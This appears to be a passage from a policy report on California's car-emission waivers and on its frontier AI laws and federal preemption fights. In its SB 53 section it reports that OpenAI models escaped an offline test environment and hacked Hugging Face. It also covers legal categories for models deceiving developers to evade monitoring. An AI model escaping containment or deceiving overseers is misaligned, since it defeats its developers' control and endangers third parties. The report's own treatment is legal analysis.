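The Senate was expected to vote that month on at least some of the four waivers that EPA had sent in June, but it did not. By 4 November it had effectively run out of time under its own rules, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026). The waivers for cars and lawn equipment therefore survived. The injunction may have contributed to the delay, but a crowded calendar before the midterm elections could also explain it.

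EPA had sent Congress the two vessel approvals 40 days later, which probably gave the Senate more time to act on them. On 3 December 2026 the Senate voted 51–46 against the rule for ships and 50–39 against the rule for harbour boats, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules* (2026). The roll call in Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026) shows that Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and John Curtis of Utah were the only Republicans to oppose the ship resolution. Both resolutions went to the President, and California is likely to sue if he signs them.

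The rule for ships requires vessels in port to plug in to electric power or capture their exhaust. LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026) cites CARB's estimate that the rule has cut smog-forming emissions by 80 percent from the types of ship it has covered since 2014. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach have spent more than $400 million on the equipment. The director of the Los Angeles port said ships would keep using it, so some of the benefit may outlast the rule.

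A lawsuit over these two resolutions would raise a question that the 2025 case does not, because Congress voted on them after a judge had told EPA that its relabelling was probably unlawful. Congress passed the earlier resolutions before any court had considered the relabelling. Ann Carlson, an environmental law professor at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute was in "uncharted territory" on the separation of powers (*California rules on air pollution from ships under challenge*, 2026).

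### How far section 209 protects a waiver

For decades California's lawyers treated the short list of grounds on which EPA can refuse a waiver as the waiver's main protection. That list doesn't restrict Congress, which can always revoke what it has granted. The main obstacle to Congress doing so was the Senate's 60-vote requirement, which protected the waivers only as long as a majority of senators agreed that they fell outside the Congressional Review Act.

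Older waivers have little protection either. Congress's time limit starts when it receives a report, and EPA had never reported its waivers because it did not consider them rules. If the Senate's reading stands, an administration could send Congress any of the more than 75 approvals California has received, however long companies have relied on them. Howell called this a "slippery slope" and pointed out that agencies could also keep a rule from Congress by calling it an order.

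Each 2025 resolution also removed the legal basis for a California rule in every other state that had copied it. Those states had no say except through their members of Congress.

Cancelling waivers by resolution depends on one party controlling both chambers and the presidency. Democrats will have a Senate majority from January 2027, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* (2026), and are projected to control the House, so further resolutions against California are unlikely for at least two years. That change in control does not restore the waivers Congress has already cancelled. After EPA withdrew part of a waiver in 2019, a new administration restored it in 2022 with another decision, but for the three cancelled in 2025, California needs either a court victory or a new act of Congress, which would have to get past a Senate filibuster and, until January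 2029, President Trump's veto.

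## California's laws on frontier AI, 2024–2026

SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, would have created a board to help supervise it. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which created no such board and imposed far fewer duties. In September 2026 he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the outside organisations that check AI companies' work. No agency does for AI everything that CARB does for cars. Four state offices share the supervision, and none of them limits what a model may do.

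### SB 1047 and its board

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines these mainly as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model acting with little human supervision. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model at a cost of more than $10 million.

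Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the developer followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

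From 2026, a developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and give the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. It would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough capacity to train a covered model and be able to cut that customer off.

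The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the market price of the computing used to train the model if a violation harmed people or property or created an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members. The governor would have appointed five, with the state senate's approval: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four, including two academics. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

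The Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's internal administration, would have written regulations and guidance, and neither could have taken effect without the board's approval. The agency would have issued regulations every year from 2027 to update the computing thresholds and to bind auditors. Its guidance would have covered how to prevent unreasonable risks. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have placed a separate Frontier Model Division under the board. The final bill gave the board no laboratory and no power to approve a model before release.

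### The veto

Supporters of SB 1047 wanted developers to take precautions before training and release because they feared harms that no lawsuit could repair afterwards. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. Opponents objected in particular to a provision that would have let the attorney general hold companies liable for harm.

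Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" without considering whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

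The objection about size was partly right. Regulators could have lowered SB 1047's computing threshold, but the bill fixed its $100 million cost floor, apart from inflation adjustments, so it would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. That is a reason to widen the bill, however, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold for the heavier duties.

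Zvi Mowshowitz objected more sharply to Newsom's preference for judging how people use a model. He argued in his newsletter, thezvi, that developers have to build such systems safely in the first place, because restrictions on use come too late to control either the users or the systems. This seems right for the harms in SB 1047, since someone who wants a pathogen will not register as a high-risk user. Newsom's approach makes more sense for decisions about loans or medical care, where the user is usually a known business.

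### The working group

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of academic experts. According to the California State Assembly, the group used empirical research, historical case studies and modelling, and published its final report in June 2025. The report favoured public disclosure of safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Its historical cases included the tobacco and energy industries, where companies had known more than the public about the harm from their products, a problem California had also faced with carmakers in 1959.

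Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and a California State Assembly analysis described it as "much narrower than its predecessor". Legislators narrowed it further by removing a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 and a provision letting the attorney general write rules. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

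### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of property damage, excluding falls in a company's share price. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

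A large developer must publish a safety framework, a document describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it responds. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

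A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially changed model. A smaller developer need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may publish the report on the day of release, and no official has to read it first, whereas a carmaker cannot sell a model in California until CARB has approved it.

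Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. This matters because companies use their newest models for months before releasing them to the public.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

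The definition of an incident is narrow. Two of its four categories require death or injury, caused by either unauthorised access to the weights or loss of control over the model. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

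In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would probably qualify only under the last category, if at all. OpenAI could dispute whether its models had deceived it and whether the risk of a catastrophe had materially risen. SB 1047 would have left OpenAI less to dispute, because it covered any "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not the model had deceived anyone.

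The Office of Emergency Services may decide that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as California's, and a company may then follow the federal rule instead. In 2012, CARB similarly began accepting carmakers' compliance with federal greenhouse-gas limits in place of its own.

**Whistleblowers.** The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence"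 that it would have dismissed the person anyway. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. An engineer who discovers a problem outside their own job must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A 14-member consortium is to plan CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster for research, and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

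SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, therefore cannot set its own rules on that risk, much as Los Angeles County cannot set its own car standards.

### Companies' own commitments as the standard

California requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its framework.

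Suppose two large developers each train a model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. One has promised in its framework to withhold any such model, while the other has promised to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both release their models after the same tests. The first company has broken the law and the second probably has not, although the danger to the public is the same. If car rules worked this way, each carmaker would choose its own limit for nitrogen oxides, and the state could fine it only for exceeding that limit.

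The law therefore gives a company a reason to promise less, though some provisions counter that incentive. A company that weakens its framework must publicly explain the change. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Rivals, customers and reporters can compare companies' frameworks. How much this restrains a company depends on whether anyone with influence over it reads the documents.

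Legislators chose this design because the main developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though in the legislature's view not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 made the practice mandatory without requiring the state to know what makes a model safe. In 1959 California could calculate a hydrocarbon limit from its clean-air goal because Haagen-Smit had measured how smog forms, but nobody had a comparable calculation for AI in 2025.

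The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, that is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and disclose incidents, but the attorney general would need another law to take action against those that do not.

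Only the legislature can change the thresholds. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions and recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review is supposed to favour definitions that outsiders can verify, but a threshold based on training computation is hard to verify because the developer holds the records.

### Outside auditors: SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed both 2026 laws on 9 September. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a process by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must publish criteria for choosing these auditors and procedures for suspending them. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

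The agency decides which auditors are competent but does not define what makes a model safe. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. A designated organisation may charge the companies it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding.

SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire an auditor, and passing an audit gives a company no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

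The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. The January 2026 version would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, the nearest thing to a successor to the Board of Frontier Models. Legislators dropped the commission before the bill passed and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, still presents the law as the first of its kind in the country.

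AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not check its own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the company during it. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that ban and delayed the start by two years.

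A registered auditor gives its report to the company that paid for it and does not have to send it to the state. The report includes any shortcomings and the limits of what the auditor could examine, and the auditor keeps the supporting evidence for 10 years. The agency may investigate complaints, remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants can mostly follow their profession's existing rules instead.

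SB 53 can indirectly make an audit compulsory. A large developer that promises an annual outside audit in its framework and then skips it has failed to comply with that framework and risks a penalty. A developer can avoid this risk by leaving the promise out.

| Task | Who does it | Law | Start or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write safety commitments | Large developers | SB 53 | January 2026 |
| Receive and review incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | January 2026 |
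| Sue for penalties | Attorney general | SB 53 | January 2026 |
| Recommend new thresholds | Department of Technology | SB 53 | January 2027 |
| Set criteria for verification organisations | Government Operations Agency | SB 813 | January 2028 |
| Propose test methods | Verification organisations | SB 813 | On applying for designation |
| Register and remove auditors | Government Operations Agency | AB 1405 | January 2029 |

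### Enforcement in the first year

The public can see little of what companies send the state under SB 53. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The attorney general must publish a similar report on whistleblowers.

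SB 53 does not specify how many people either office must assign to the work or what expertise they need, and it provides no money for them. SB 813 also appropriates no money, and fees from auditors are to fund the registry. The Government Operations Agency may hire strong technical staff before 2028, but the legislature has left that to later budgets.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has been the most active enforcer. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general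 subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta also said that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments.

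The claims in that report rest on public nuisance law and the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, both much older than SB 53. Under the older laws, a court can order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. The state also does not have to show that the attack fits SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The two routes can overlap, since AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also alleges deceptive safety claims, and SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

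The case will probably test how far general law applies to how a company tests its models. The state must prove what happened in July, and it started from an event that OpenAI and Hugging Face had already made public. CARB, by contrast, had to devise its own test to refute Volkswagen's explanations.

CBS News reported that Newsom also responded with an executive order that aims to speed up the state's oversight of AI and calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down fully.

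### New York and Illinois

Newsom hoped that other states would copy SB 53, but in the first exchange of ideas, California and New York influenced each other. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that SB 53 "mirrors" the New York measure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

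Like California, New York requires large developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks and to report safety incidents, and it relies on the companies' own plans instead of a limit set by the state. The legislature's original version would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have, but Governor Hochul's changes removed that ban.

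New York's law gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office to supervise frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, whereas California divides these duties among several agencies. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation in New York is $3 million, three times California's maximum.

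Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. California's legislators considered the same duty in SB 1047, with audits from 2026, and in an early version of SB 53, with audits from 2030, but neither provision became law. Illinois would need qualified auditors in 2028, the year California's criteria for choosing them are due and a year before California's registry has to open. A developer that has to pay for an audit in Illinois could use the same report elsewhere, so California may get regular audits of its largest AI companies without requiring them.

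No federal law requires these states to match California's text, as section 177 does for cars. This hardly matters for reporting deadlines, because a company can satisfy both California and New York by sending every report within 72 hours. Different definitions of an incident would be more awkward, since a company might have to report an event to New York that it could lawfully withhold from California. It still would not have to build a different model for each state.

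## State AI rules without a waiver: federal preemption and the courts

California did not ask a federal agency for permission to enact SB 53, because no federal law prohibited it. The same was true of its car emissions rules until 1967, when Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California seek a waiver.

Courts also start by assuming that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) traces this assumption to *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), in which the Supreme Court required a "clear and manifest purpose" of Congress before federal law could displace such a power. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court allowed a patient's lawsuit under Vermont law despite extensive federal regulation of drug labelling. To show that federal law already displaces SB 53, a developer would need a federal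 scheme that covers frontier safety or conflicts with the state's rules. The nearest thing so far is an improvised order. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. A company can obey such an order and still publish its safety framework.

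The lack of a federal authorization matters more because of the provisions that come with it than because of the permission itself. Section 209 and related provisions shield California's car rules from Commerce Clause suits, cap the number of standards for a new car at two, let other states copy California's standards, and give federal officials only narrow grounds for refusing a waiver. SB 53 has none of these provisions, and some would be much more useful to an AI law than others.

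### Pork, slaughterhouses and models trained out of state

The Supreme Court's main recent ruling on the dormant Commerce Clause, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California law on pork. Proposition 12, which the state's voters approved in 2018, bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, or from the offspring of those pigs. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns lived in other states. Two farm groups sued, claiming the rule would add about 9 percent to the cost of raising a pig. The court upheld the dismissal of their case.

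The groups did not claim that California favoured its own farmers, the kind of discrimination courts treat most severely. They argued that a state may almost never enact a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere, a rule all nine justices rejected. They also argued that the law failed the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) because its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed any benefit to Californians. They lost on this by only 5–4, and the majority disagreed about why. Of the five, three thought that judges have no way to weigh farmers' money against voters' moral views, and four thought that the groups had not alleged a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have let the case continue. Six justices accepted that courts may still strike down an even-handed law whose burden on interstate trade is out of proportion to its benefits.

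If a company trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in California, a California rule requiring the company to publish its safety framework would cost it little and would almost certainly survive a court challenge. A rule requiring it to run certain tests before offering the model to Californians would resemble Proposition 12, since it would make a sale in the state depend on what happened elsewhere. The company could run the tests once and use the results everywhere, so the burden would probably be modest.

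A rule on how to train the model would be harder to defend. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's specification and sell the others in Ohio, at a cost. Few developers would train a second model for one state when a training run can cost more than $100 million, so a California training rule would in practice set the design for the whole country. *Ross* does not forbid such a rule outright, but Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, who voted with the majority, accepted the weighing test and found only that the farm groups had failed to show a large enough burden. They might find one in an AI case. Courts protect interstate commerce partly because outsiders have no vote on the laws that burden them. California would reply that most of the large developers operate in the state and can lobby its legislature, as they did against SB 1047.

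SB 53 has a weakness that Proposition 12 did not. The pork law and the car standards apply to sales in California, but SB 53 applies to a company once it starts training a large enough model, and some of its duties concern models that the company uses only internally. This hardly matters for a developer based in San Francisco, because a state may regulate businesses within its borders. But if a developer had no office or customers in California, the state would be regulating conduct with no connection to it, which the Supreme Court did not endorse in *Ross*. The legislature could fix this by tying the duties to offering a model in California.

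In an earlier pig case, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down another of California's sales bans, on meat from animals that could not walk, because the Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouses. As Bullock recounts, the court reasoned that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and that if such bans were allowed, any state could get around the federal law by regulating sales. California won the 2023 case because Congress had enacted no such bar on the state rules at issue there.

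Congress's consent would remove the Commerce Clause risk altogether. That protection matters little for the disclosure duties California has actually imposed, but it could decide a case about technical rules on training. Consent would not protect against every constitutional claim, because Congress cannot authorize a state to violate free speech. SB 53 consists largely of orders to publish things, so a free speech challenge is probably a greater risk to it than a Commerce Clause challenge. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit likewise left the free speech objections to California's car maintenance rules for a separate lawsuit, regardless of the waiver.

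### Fifty possible standards

Nothing limits the number of state AI laws. The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, because he assumed preemption would speed up AI adoption.

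The number of bills overstates the problem for frontier developers. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, argues that most such bills never become law and that the vast majority of those that do put no meaningful burden on developers. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and he calls their transparency provisions substantially identical. Differences in paperwork also cost companies less than differences in engine design. Other subjects, such as online safety, provide better examples of conflict. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told the December 2026 panel that online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while other rules restrict the personal information they would need to do it.

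The car law's limit of two standards mainly benefited carmakers, and it made California's exception tolerable to them. No such limit protects AI companies, so they have a continuing reason to ask Congress to displace state laws. The lack of a limit therefore also hurts California, but the harm is political pressure, not a legal defect.

States lose almost nothing by having no equivalent of section 177 for AI. Congress wrote that section because it had taken away states' power to regulate emissions from new cars, and the section only lets them copy California's rules. Any state may copy SB 53 now, without a federally approved plan or a two-year wait, and may improve on it, as Illinois did by requiring audits. A right to copy would not have helped Utah's legislators much when the White House opposed their bill in February 2026. Section 177 also did not protect the states that had copied California's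 electric car quotas when Congress cancelled the waiver those quotas depended on.

### Whether a waiver would last longer

EPA can refuse a waiver on only a few grounds, but that limit did not protect California's greenhouse-gas waivers from two Republican administrations, or save the three that Congress cancelled in 2025. Congress could cancel those three by simple majority only because EPA had made decisions that senators agreed to treat as rules.

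SB 53 does not depend on a federal decision that a new administration could withdraw or Congress could disapprove. To override the law, Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, or fit preemption into a budget bill. In this respect a state AI law is safer without a waiver, but it also lacks a federal statute that recognizes the state's role. Opponents of SB 53 would therefore be asking Congress to settle a new question, whereas opponents of California's car standards have to persuade it to undo an arrangement dating from 1967.

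### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems for ten years. The clause set no federal rules to replace the state ones. Bullock writes that over the following weeks its backers renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted laws of general application, cut the period to five years and tied it to new federal broadband funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

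Bullock considers the clause's breadth unprecedented. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 also barred state rules without substituting federal ones, but it covered only airlines' "rates, routes, or services", and Congress passed it after decades of experience with air travel. States kept their laws on pilots' licences, airport zoning and lost luggage. He describes a similar history for electricity. Cities regulated it at first, states began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over wholesale trade between states. He says Congress has always worked out how it wanted to regulate a technology before displacing state law. Cars fit this pattern, since the federal government had power to set exhaust limits from 1965 and Congress barred state limits two years later.

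Republicans tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, this time hoping to use the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025). That failed too, and on 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to federal broadband money not needed for building networks.

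An executive order cannot void a state statute. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days of the order. The White House in effect acknowledged it on 20 March 2026, when it sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

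Colorado has been the main target. Its AI Act of 2024 dealt with bias in automated decisions about people, such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, the legislature replaced it with a law based mostly on notifying the people affected. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits therefore led Colorado to change its law without establishing that federal law displaced it. Connecticut resisted similar industry pressure when Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him on 7 May to veto.

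On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The FTC's theory is that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, judges will interpret the statute for themselves, as they have had to since the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine in 2024. The theory would also work poorly against SB 53, because publishing a safety plan and reporting an accident to the state do not require a company to deceive anyone or treat anyone unfairly. According to Broadband Breakfast, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a ruling by the end of November 2026.

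### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Congress's most serious attempt to preempt state AI laws since the moratorium offered federal rules in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft took many of its safety provisions from the state laws.

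The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override existing state laws. Bullock argues that it would, and his case is more convincing because he works through the wording. He expected courts to judge a law by what it does, not by how its drafters label it, as the Supreme Court had in the slaughterhouse case. On that approach, the draft would also have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned Congress that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast.

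The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, is narrower. Section 9(b), in the text on Rep. Trahan's website, bars a state from adopting or enforcing any law "that imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- what developers must disclose about catastrophic risks;
- audits and other outside verification of how they handle those risks;
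- the reporting of safety and security incidents.

The bill leaves alone general laws that do not target AI developers, most rules for the companies and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' own purchasing. California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI could therefore go ahead. As introduced, the bill would keep the ban in place until Congress repealed it, whereas the ban in the June draft had a time limit. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind the failed bill, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The federal bill also gives states no way to apply for an exception.

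The bill's sponsors meant it to displace existing state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. But the word "new" could mean either duties beyond those in the federal act or duties that a state adopts after the act passes. SB 53, in force since January 2026, would survive under the second reading. The words "adopt or enforce" support the sponsors' reading, because a state mostly enforces laws it already has.

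The incident clause covers any AI model, but the federal duty to report applies only to developers above 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require a smaller developer to report the theft of its model, and federal law would not require it either.

None of the three areas plainly covers a limit on what a model may do, so a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the one in SB 1047, might not be preempted. But the audit clause covers any requirement to obtain certification "or other approval" before release. California could perhaps forbid dangerous models, then, but it could not require approval before release, as CARB does through its Executive Orders. A court might avoid this odd result by finding that a state limit conflicts with the federal scheme. The exception for rules on users also suggests that the drafters expected state duties on training and release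 to be preempted.

In return, the country would get stronger rules than any state has. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum contents for safety frameworks. Bullock reports that xAI complies with SB 53 through a bare, general document that California has no realistic way to improve. Federally licensed verifiers would continually assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the disclosure and audit rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, except against violations the US attorney general was already pursuing.

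Discussing the June draft in July, Bullock argued that only the federal government has the staff and experience for this kind of rule-writing. He expects that auditors chosen and paid by AI companies will compete to give those companies the least trouble, and he doubts that Illinois can prevent it. But he also noted that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety. Under section 9(b), states could not step in if the department neglected its work. Nine states adopted California's truck limits in the early 2000s to guard against similar neglect at EPA. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, asked in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that state laws stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. Section 9 does not delay preemption in this way.

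### The floor outlined in November

The midterm elections gave the Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, with majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change section 9(b) to floor preemption, so that the federal act would override only weaker state laws. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, she is also adding disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

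By the end of November she had not released the full text. The existing bill expires with the current Congress in early January, so she will have to introduce a new one. A Democratic House could pass it easily, but it would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and President Trump seems unlikely to sign a bill that would let California be as strict as it liked. House Democrats have not decided how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on it, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to help write bills.

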